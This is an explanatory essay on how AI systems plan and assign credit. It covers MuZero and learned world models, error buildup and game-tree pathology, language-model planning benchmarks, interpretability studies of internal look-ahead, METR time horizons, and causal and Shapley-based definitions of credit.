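AlphaZero needed the rules of the game to look ahead, but MuZero learned its own model of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it to predict only the reward, the value and the best move, several steps ahead. One part of the network turned the current board or screen into a list of numbers, a second part updated the list for each imagined action, and a third part computed the predictions from it.

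These numbers did not have to describe the actual board. In the key-and-door task, a model like this could ignore every left and right tile, since they never affect the reward. Such a model is called value equivalent, because planning in it gives the same returns as planning in the real environment. But a model that keeps only what matters for one reward may lack information needed for a different goal, whereas a robot with a full map can plan a route to any office.

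MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Go, its play kept improving as search time increased to ten seconds per move, as it would have with a perfect model, even though it had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds. Search helped much less in 57 Atari video games, where scores rose only slightly with more simulations and leveled off at around 100. The network performed well with just one simulation. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may have been less accurate for these games, and that by the end of training the network had already learned what search could add.

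### Learning from imagined steps

An agent can also use its model between decisions, to train itself. In Dyna, an approach that Richard Sutton introduced around 1990, the agent uses each real step to update both its value estimates and its model. It then picks states and actions it has met before, uses the model to predict what would follow, and updates its value estimates from these imagined steps as if they were real.

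In the key-and-door task, the simplest update passes a reward back only one step, so after its first success the agent learns only that trying the door is worthwhile when it has the key. It could walk the corridor a hundred more times to carry this information back to the start. With a model, it can instead simulate the steps along the corridor, working backward from the door until taking the key also has a high value. The agent can then use these values to choose actions without searching.

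One version of MuZero searched its old games again with its latest network, which gave it new training targets without any new play. With 200 million frames of experience per Atari game, its median score was 731% of a human tester's. The best earlier agent that learned without a model reached 431% with the same experience.

### Errors in a learned model

When an agent imagines many steps, each prediction becomes the input for the next, so small errors build up. Suppose a learned model of the key-and-door task has a 1% chance, at each step of the corridor, of wrongly making the agent's key vanish or appear. After 100 steps, an agent that took the key has it in 57% of imagined rollouts, and an agent that left it has it in 43%. The true figures are 100% and 0%, so the model hides most of the effect of taking the key, the one early choice that matters.

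Planning can make this worse because the agent looks for the plan with the highest predicted value, which is often one whose value the model overestimates. Suppose an agent compares ten plans that are all worth 0, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking plan will appear to be worth about 1.5. With 100 plans, the figure is about 2.5, so a more thorough search finds larger errors. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a survey, describes planners that assign high value to plans that could never succeed in the real environment. In Dyna, where the agent also learns from its imagined steps, researchers call this "hallucinating value".

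One way to limit a model's errors is to keep rollouts short, so that the errors have less time to build up. Another is to train the model on its own predictions over several steps, so that it learns to handle imperfect inputs. A third is to train several models separately and distrust a plan when they disagree. If one model predicts a 90% chance of success and four others predict 10%, the first has probably made an error that the planner would otherwise exploit. This doesn't help when all the models make the same mistake, as they may in situations their training data didn't cover. Value-equivalent models such as MuZero's do not have to predict irrelevant details, so errors in those details cannot affect the plan.

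### When deeper search chooses worse moves

Even with a perfect model of the rules, looking further ahead can lead to worse decisions. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, showed that in an infinite class of games, searching deeper makes the choice of move increasingly random.

The cause is how minimax combines errors. Suppose a program can tell a won position from a lost one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. If a position has two possible moves and both lose, minimax will rate the position as won if the program misjudges either move, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. One more level of search has almost doubled the error. If both moves win, minimax is wrong only if the program misjudges both, so the error falls to 1%. Whether searching deeper helps overall depends on the mix of positions and on how closely the values of neighboring positions are related.

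This was puzzling because practical game programs clearly played better when they searched deeper. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) found that deeper search stops making decisions worse in a model with real-valued scores and suitable assumptions about their errors. But Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found the effect in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle with no opponent. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary of the results, the effect is strongest when each position has many moves, neighboring positions differ widely in value, and the evaluation can take only a few values. *Thinking Too Much* studied it in pathfinding on maps from commercial computer games, where there is also little time for deeper search.

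Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau argue in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* that every game both players could win should have some parts where searching deeper leads to worse decisions. They modified minimax to detect these parts and stop searching there.

Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether Monte Carlo tree search has the same problem. They built artificial games in which they could set how often a wrong move turns a win into a loss. In the harshest version, where every wrong move loses, they proved that UCT can get worse with more search even if it evaluates each position perfectly. It backs up averages, so one winning reply can get lost among many losing ones. However, the proof requires the exploration constant *c* to be at least

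$$\sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2\ln N}}$$

for a search of *N* positions. For 100 positions this is about 330, compared with 1 in the example above. A search with such a large constant spreads its effort almost evenly and largely ignores what it has learned. Their experiments are more relevant to practice, since they found the effect in a range of these games. Real chess has some of the same harshness. In 40% to 50% of the positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternative moves would have changed who was winning, according to the chess engine Stockfish.

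### How far ahead learned models can plan

Many recent world models for robots work from video. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and a predictor estimates how an action will change it. To plan, the robot predicts the results of many short action sequences and picks the one whose result is closest to an image of the goal. It usually carries out only the first action, then takes a new image and plans again.

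*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tests how far ahead this works on simulated robot-arm tasks that take an expert 16 to 53 steps. With five-step rollouts, the models reliably ranked an expert's actions above random ones only when the target was at most five to ten steps away. A predictor 81 times larger made more accurate predictions but did not extend this range.

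They then replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly. The robot succeeded in 92% of attempts when the target was five steps away, but in only 41% when it was 20 steps away, almost the same as the 40% achieved with the learned model. So prediction errors did not cause most of the failures at that distance. The robot chose the actions that brought it closest to the target within five steps, but progress sometimes requires a detour, such as moving the gripper into position before grasping an object.

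This exposes a cost of short rollouts. They limit the buildup of errors, but they leave the planner dependent on how well it scores the last state it imagines. Alrasheed and colleagues compared several remedies on tasks where the goal was far away:

| Planning method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Five-step rollouts, without looking again after the start | 23% |
| Five-step rollouts, replanning after each real step | 30% |
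| Thirty-step rollouts with replanning, same total computation | 47% |
| Thirty-step rollouts with replanning, six times the computation | 52% |
| Five-step rollouts with replanning and subgoals five steps ahead | 76% |

Longer rollouts helped despite the extra prediction errors, and nearby subgoals helped most. But the subgoals came from an expert's demonstration of the same task, and a robot facing a new task would have to find its own.

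Restricting the planner's choices also helps. In the same study, a separate robot policy proposed eight action sequences at each step, and the world model chose among them using subgoals. This raised the policy's success rate from 65% to 77%. On tasks with new objects or movements, the rate stayed near zero because none of the proposed sequences were good. *LeFlow* (2026) likewise replaces most of the search with a learned generator of plans, which cut planning time roughly tenfold on four benchmarks. It still plans only a short distance ahead, partly because prediction errors build up over longer rollouts.

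Researchers disagree about how much those errors matter. A common test is TwoRoom, in which an agent has to pass through a door in a dividing wall. *Beyond the Next Step* (2026) attributes LeWorldModel's failures there to compounding error, because the model's predicted path drifts and never gets through the door. For goals 100 steps away, a model trained to predict over steps of varying length raised the success rate from 36% to 68%. But that figure uses the best of three planners for each task, so part of the gain may come from the choice of planner.

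In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) reproduced the same model and concluded instead that the fault lay in the score, which was the squared distance between latent states. The model's predictions remained useful for at least 75 steps, and the planner looked only 25 steps ahead. But the score stopped rising beyond about 80 units of real distance and fell beyond about 120, so the agent could improve its score by moving away from the goal. In 26 of 37 failed attempts, it ended up farther from the goal than it had started.

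Singh then changed only the score, keeping the same model. The new score came from a small network trained on recorded runs to estimate how many steps separate two images. With it, success on goals 100 steps away rose from 26% to 98%. A score based on the agent's actual position reached only 88%, because two points on opposite sides of a wall can be close together but many steps apart. The learned score accounted for the wall. This is strong evidence that the original score caused most of the failures in this model, although it comes from one simple environment and 50 attempts per condition.

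The result was weaker on the weights that LeWorldModel's creators released, whose predictions were less accurate. Planning with the original score reached 14% of the distant goals, compared with 34% for the learned step count and 70% for the position-based score. The step count worked well on real images, with an average error of about 10 steps, but the error rose to 18 on the states that the model imagined. The 34% was measured after training the step count on imagined states as well, which removed most of the extra error.

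## How well do language models plan ahead?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using everything it has written so far as input for the next token. Unlike a chess program or a robot planner, it has no separate procedure that searches among actions. It can still plan by writing out and revising steps, by exploring several continuations, by calling a classical planner, or by internally selecting later words before it writes the earlier ones.

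### Planning in text, with search and with a planner

Writing steps down gives the model a working memory. In the three-block problem, it can note that C is on A and so has to move first, and keep track of which blocks are clear after each move. Reasoning models, which companies train to write out long reasoning before they answer, also go back and change steps that fail.

Models do not always catch their own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, cites evidence that self-correction is unreliable without outside feedback. However, *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports that models produced better plans when they critiqued and revised their own work without such feedback.

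An agent also has to decide how often to plan. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents used software tools to work with data. Agents that wrote a full plan at the start and replanned only when necessary were as accurate as those that reasoned before every action, but used a third to half as many tokens.

Tree of Thoughts (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is a tree search method in which the model proposes several next steps, rates the result of each, and continues from the best ones. In one test, the model must combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, it might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, and then rate how likely those numbers are to make 24. They can, since 4 × (10 − 4) = 24. GPT-4 solved 4% of these puzzles with a single written chain of reasoning and 74% with Tree of Thoughts.

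Later methods use Monte Carlo tree search and also have the language model predict the result of each action. *PlanU* (2025) compared several methods on block stacking with three small models. Its own method, designed for uncertain outcomes, did best. RAP, an earlier method based on Monte Carlo tree search, came next, followed by Tree of Thoughts and then a single chain of reasoning. All the tree methods depend on how well the model rates unfinished attempts. If it rates a dead end as promising, the search explores it further.

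The model can also leave the search to a classical planner. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model translates a request in ordinary English into PDDL, a standard format, derived from STRIPS, for describing planning problems. A planner then looks for a plan, a checking program reports any errors, and the model corrects its translation, for up to four rounds. The plan is certain to be valid for the problem as the model wrote it. But if the translation leaves out a rule, such as the rule that only a clear block can move, the planner will solve the wrong problem.

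### Block stacking with disguised names

PlanBench, which Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests whether language models can produce valid plans. Its best-known problems involve stacking three to five blocks, and each can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. A disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the same rules but gives the actions unrelated names, such as "attack" for picking up a block and "feast" for taking one off another. The new names make no difference to a classical planner. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems but fewer than 5% of the disguised ones, which suggested that it relied more on familiar wording than on the rules. In 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones.

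The best recent models solve nearly all the problems in these tests. La Malfa and colleagues found that Gemini-3-flash solved 97% of Mystery Blocksworld problems on its own, and adding a planner made almost no difference. GPT-5.4 solved only 33% alone and 100% with the planner. The 33% probably understates the model's ability. Across four PlanBench tests, GPT-5.4 averaged 28% alone, while the smaller, older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. GPT-5.4 may have run with little or no written reasoning.

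*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) set a harder test, with 360 newly generated problems of eight types, including block stacking with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a program checked every plan. In the disguised version, random strings replaced all the names.

| System | Solved, original names | Solved, disguised names |
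|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the strongest classical planner on the original problems and almost matched it on the disguised ones. Its written reasoning showed that it consistently recognized four of the eight puzzle types from their structure alone and never recognized the other four. But it solved seven fewer problems in each group when the names were disguised, so recognition does not explain most of its success.

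The models can also write very long plans. Several valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one with 1,729 steps for an elevator problem. But plan length is a poor measure of difficulty. In block stacking, Gemini often used the easy method of putting every block on the table first. It did much worse when several planetary rovers had to coordinate, solving 16 of 45 problems while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The classical planners used a single processor core, often for only a few seconds, while the language models needed clusters of specialized chips.

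A short plan is harder to find than a valid one. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on block problems in which each tower holds at most one block that the goal mentions. The shortest plan for *n* such blocks then has

$$2\sum_{b} \text{depth}(b) + 2(n-1)$$

actions, where depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of block *b*. Removing each covering block takes two actions, lifting it and putting it down, and so does placing each goal block after the first. For ten goal blocks with three blocks on top of each, the total is 78.

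Gemini produced shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks, while LAMA had difficulty at about 25. But LAMA had only 60 seconds per problem, and the formula gives a simple recipe that a model can follow. The recipe works less well in a version with two goal blocks in each tower. Gemini still solved about 58% of those problems, but the share it solved with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Even the 21% is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of near-perfect optimality.

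### Planning inside the network

A network might also plan in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers often look for a plan with a probe, a small classifier trained to read particular information from the activations. A probe can show that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes.

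*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. The researchers built a simplified copy of the network whose internal features often correspond to recognizable concepts. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

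When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green". Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the injected word about 70% of the time. In the rabbit poem, the intervention worked only at the line break, so the model had stored its choice there.

This is good evidence that the model picks the last word early and writes the rest of the line to reach it. It does not show that the model imagines several complete lines and compares them, or that it plans more than a few words ahead. But *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, improvised on the same poetry task. When it wrote code, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even on similar problems.

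Research on Sokoban shows more about how a plan forms. In this puzzle the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a search procedure or a model of the rules. For each square of the board, they trained probes to predict whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions mapped the route the agent planned for each box.

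The network makes three passes of internal computation before every move, and the map improved from one pass to the next. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, like a search from both ends. To test whether the network used the map, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the activations to mark the long one. The agent tended to take the long route. So the stored route affects the agent's moves, although editing it does not show how the network compares routes. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a Sokoban network with only 1.29 million parameters and found that it sometimes walked in circles in difficult positions, which gave it more time to compute.

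*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero with its search switched off. The researchers used puzzles with one clearly best line of play: the program's move, the opponent's reply, and the program's next move. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers replaced the activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position that had a different best move. Replacing the activations for the square where the program's second move would land had an unusually large effect on its choice of first move. A probe could also predict that second move with 92% accuracy.

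The network therefore uses information about a later move when it chooses the current one. This is look-ahead, but the experiment does not show that the network compares many lines, as a tree search does. The experiment also covered only positions with a single best line. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, found signs that the same network considers alternative lines and looks as far as seven moves ahead, though how far depended heavily on the position.

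### Carrying out a long plan

An agent can have a correct plan and still fail to carry it out. PlanBench does not test this, since, as *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) points out, its problems are static and the model never has to execute its plan. The standard worry about execution is that small errors add up. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and any error ruins the run, the chance of completing *t* steps is *p<sup>t</sup>*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to get the number of steps an agent can complete with probability *s*:

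$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed with 50% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | about 7 |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,930 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, but it makes the tasks the model can manage about ten times longer.

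Real agents do better than the formula predicts in some cases and worse in others. They can do better because many mistakes can be fixed. For example, an agent that writes faulty code can run it, read the error message and correct the code. If an agent with a 1% error rate fixes nine in ten of its errors, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that models could handle longer tasks mainly because they had become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) trains models specifically to back out of wrong branches.

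On the other hand, mistakes can lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning, using a task that needs no planning. They gave the model a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

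Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. Even with a completely correct history, smaller models were less accurate by turn 100, so the length of the conversation caused part of the decline. Very large models showed little of this effect. However, the more errors the history contained, the more errors all of these models made next, which the researchers call self-conditioning. A likely cause is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so wrong sums in the history make further wrong sums more likely.

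Self-conditioning doesn't change the 37% figure, which assumes that the first error ruins the run. It does lower the success rate when the agent can repair errors. If the error rate of the agent that repairs nine in ten errors rises from 1% to 5% after its first mistake, its chance of completing 100 steps drops from 90% to about 80%.

Models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem. The accuracy of the Qwen3 reasoning models at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training that rewards correct results may make a model less likely to imitate its own history, and that the model reasons anew each turn because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns. Deleting old turns also helped models that did not reason first.

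Reasoning also increased the number of additions a model could do in one response. Large models that answered directly could do no more than about six. With reasoning, and a required accuracy of 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro could do 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. But addition is unusually easy to split into independent parts, so these figures do not apply to tasks in which each step depends on the last.

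Errors are also correlated between attempts at the same task. GPT-5 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that it always succeeds on about a third of these tasks, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If each of METR's six runs per task had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would pass all six on fewer than 2% of tasks. An agent that fails a task will therefore often fail again when rerun.

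### What METR's time horizons measure

METR summarizes how long a task an agent can handle in a single number, the time horizon, which is measured in human working time rather than steps. METR records how long skilled people take on its tasks, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon may work for much less than two hours, since it usually finishes tasks much faster than a person would.

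In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the horizon at about 110 minutes for leading models such as OpenAI's o3. It had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's latest evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, some abilities are still improving exponentially, and the doubling time on METR's earlier chart was four months.

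A 50% success rate is too low for many uses. If the chance of failure were the same for every minute of human work, a 16-hour horizon at 50% success would shrink to about five hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%. These figures are only illustrative, and METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more short tasks to measure one accurately.

Estimates of how fast AI time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal growth in human time also doesn't mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed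 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A time horizon also combines planning with knowledge, execution and recovery, so we can't tell from it which of them improved. METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most jobs, and the person attempting them starts without the background that an experienced employee would have. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the results greatly overstate what models do in practice. At an 80% success rate, Naam's benchmark-based estimates are 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam derived those estimates from a general index of AI capability rather than METR's direct measurements,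 so part of the gap may come from the conversion.

METR's newer tests suggest that models are weak at work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's account of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

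## What does it mean for one action to deserve credit?

After a run ends, a designer may want to know how much each action contributed to the result. The answer depends on what "contributed" means. Researchers have proposed many measures, which give different answers even on a task with only two choices that matter.

Pignatelli and colleagues write all of them in one general form:

$$K: \mathcal{C} \times \mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{G} \to \mathcal{Y}$$

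The function *K* takes a context, an action and a goal, and returns a measure of the action's influence on the goal, usually a single number. The context must describe the present situation. It can also include what happened earlier, the policy the agent will follow next, or the rest of the run as it actually went. The rival definitions of credit are different choices of *K*.

### Four scores for one successful run

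In one run of the key-and-door task, the agent took the key, walked the corridor and opened the door. As before, its policy is to take the key half the time and try the door half the time.

The action value of taking the key is 0.5, because an agent with the key goes on to try the door in half of its runs. Trying the door with the key has an action value of 1. But each of the 100 corridor steps also has an action value of 0.5, whichever tile the agent picks, because the agent already has the key. An action value measures the agent's prospects after an action, which depend partly on what its earlier actions achieved.

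The advantage removes that inheritance by subtracting the value of the state in which the agent acted. Taking the key has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, trying the door has 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and every corridor step has 0. These add up to 0.75, which is the reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.25. The same holds in any task where each action has one certain result, because each action starts from the value the previous one reached, so the intermediate values cancel. The advantages therefore divide up the difference between the run's reward and the agent's average reward, rather than the whole reward.

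The leave-one-out difference compares the run with a version that lacks one action:

$$D_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Here *N* is the set of actions in the run, and *v*(*S*) is the reward if the agent takes only the actions in *S* and replaces the others with some default, such as leaving the key or walking past the door. The reward drops from 1 to 0 if the agent either leaves the key or walks past the door, so each action scores 1 and the total is twice the reward. Fink and Yang's test for useless actions in a plan, which removes one action at a time, is a yes-or-no version of this measure.

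The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides what a group earns among its members. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines it by letting the players arrive in a random order and averaging how much each one adds on arrival. The formula, as given by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|!}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} |S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

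If actions are the players, the key and the door each complete the pair in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5. This division is attractive because of a theorem, also given by Jackson and colleagues, that it is the only one in which the shares sum to the full reward, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who adds nothing gets nothing, and a player's share in two combined games is the sum of its shares in each.

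| Measure | Taking the key | Each corridor step | Trying the door | Total for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 51.5 |
| Advantage | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Leave-one-out difference | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

### Credit depends on what the agent does next

Suppose the agent tries the door with probability *q* when it has the key. In a successful run, the advantage of taking the key is then 0.5*q*, and the advantage of trying the door is 1 − *q*. If the agent goes from trying the door half the time to trying it every time, the two advantages change from 0.25 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0, although the steps in the run are the same. Taking the key becomes more useful because the agent now always uses it, and trying the door has no advantage because the agent would do it anyway. If the agent also learns to take the key every time, both advantages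 are 0, even though the run would fail if either action were left out.

Pignatelli and colleagues make the same point about a key that the agent picks up but never uses. They add that most learned estimates of action value do not take the policy as an input. When the policy changes, these estimates are out of date until further training. Some researchers therefore feed a description of the policy into the network, so that its estimates change as soon as the policy does.

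Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, defines credit as a contrast between two branches that start from the same state:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau^{a}) - R(\tau^{a'})\right]$$

One branch contains the actual action *a* and the other a reference action *a′*, and *R* is the reward at the end of each. Whoever uses the formula has to state how to choose the reference action and how both branches continue. For taking the key in the original task, with *q* = 0.5, three reasonable choices give three answers:

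| Reference action | What happens afterwards | Credit for taking the key |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's average choice | The agent follows its usual policy | 0.25 |
| Leaving the key | The agent follows its usual policy | 0.5 |
| Leaving the key | The agent repeats the later actions of the actual run | 1 |

The top row is the advantage and the bottom row is the leave-one-out difference. Zhang argues that researchers should not merge such quantities into one unspecified number called credit.

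Some philosophers take a similar view of causes in general, holding that a claim about a cause is incomplete until the speaker names the alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) discusses a woman who steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. Stealing the cake made her ill compared with leaving the shop with nothing, but not compared with paying for the same cake.

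### A spare key

Now there is also a spare key next to the first one, and either key opens the door. In this run the agent takes both. Removing one key doesn't change the outcome, so the leave-one-out difference is 0 for each key and 1 for the door. By this measure neither key mattered, although the agent needed at least one of them to open the door.

The Shapley value avoids this result. In four of the six possible orders of the three actions, at least one key comes before the door, so trying the door brings the reward. In the other two, the door comes first and the next key brings the reward. The door therefore gets 2/3 of the credit and each key gets 1/6.

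Shapley found the same numbers in a market with two right gloves and one left glove, where a pair sells for $1 and a single glove is worth nothing. Each owner of a right glove gets about 17 cents, and the owner of the left glove gets about 67 cents. Under pure competition, the price of a right glove would be zero, because there is one too many. The Shapley value still gives each owner of a right glove something, but that share shrinks quickly as right gloves are added, to about 8 cents with three and 5 cents with four.

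The advantages depend on the order of the actions. If the agent takes each key with probability 0.5 and tries the door with probability 0.5, the starting value is 0.375. Taking the first key raises it to 0.5, an advantage of 0.125. Taking the spare has an advantage of 0 because the agent already has a key. The advantage of trying the door is again 0.5. The calculation resembles a Shapley value that uses only the order in which the actions happened, with the agent's usual behavior in place of the actions still to come.

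### Overdetermination and pre-emption

The leave-one-out difference is a numerical version of the but-for test used in law. Under this test, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes how the test fails when a backup would have produced the same outcome. In one example, lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned the forest down. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the agent that carries two keys is another case of it.

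In a case of pre-emption, one cause produces an effect before another can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a standard example in which two assassins aim at a dictator, and one holds fire after seeing the other shoot and kill him. Only the assassin who fired killed the dictator, even though the other would have killed him otherwise.

An agent can produce the same pattern by itself. Suppose it takes the spare key only when it does not have the first one. In a successful run, it takes the first key, leaves the spare and opens the door. If it had left the first key, it would have taken the spare and succeeded anyway. Taking the first key therefore fails the but-for test and has an advantage of 0, even though the agent used that key to open the door.

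In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed handling such cases by looking for a chain of events, each of which depends on the one before. Once the agent is halfway down the corridor, it is too late to go back for the spare, so whether the door opens depends on the agent having the first key at that point, which in turn depends on the agent having taken it. This chain connects taking the first key to opening the door, and no such chain starts from the spare.

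Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl took a different approach, which computer scientists now often use. They describe a situation with equations that give the value of each variable in terms of others, and test a possible cause while holding some other variables fixed. Versions appeared in 2001 and 2005, and Halpern simplified them in 2015. In the simplified version, *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

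1. *X* = *x* and φ both happened.
2. There is another value *x′* and a set of variables *W*, held at the values *w* they actually had, such that φ would not have happened with *X* = *x′* and *W* = *w*.
3. No smaller part of *X* = *x* meets the first two conditions.

In symbols, for a model *M* and background circumstances *u*, the second condition is

$$(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$$

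For the agent with the backup habit, let *W* be its choice at the spare key, and hold that choice fixed at "leave". The run then fails if the agent doesn't take the first key, so taking that key was a cause. In the ordinary task, taking the key and opening the door are both causes even with nothing held fixed, and the corridor steps are not.

When the agent carries both keys, its success doesn't depend on either key alone, whatever else is held fixed at its actual value. On this test, taking both keys is the cause, and taking each key is only part of it. The 2001 and 2005 versions count taking each key as a cause in its own right, because they let the tester suppose that the agent had left the other key behind. Lewis thought that people have no clear judgment about such cases, so the cases are a poor test of any theory.

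Whether an action counts as a cause also depends on how much detail the model includes. Suppose the agent puts the first key in the lock and the spare stays in its pocket. If the model has a variable for which key turned the lock, the tester can hold fixed the fact that the spare did not turn it. Taking the first key then counts as a cause, but taking the spare does not. The Shapley value is 1/6 for each key with or without this variable, because it depends only on which combinations of actions succeed. It therefore can't distinguish overdetermination from pre-emption. Halpern considers it a strength that the causal verdict is sensitive to the model, since including the mechanism signals that someone cares about it. But this sensitivity also means that two people can disagree about a cause while agreeing on the result of every possible action. Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way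 to prove a definition right, and aims only to show that it is useful.

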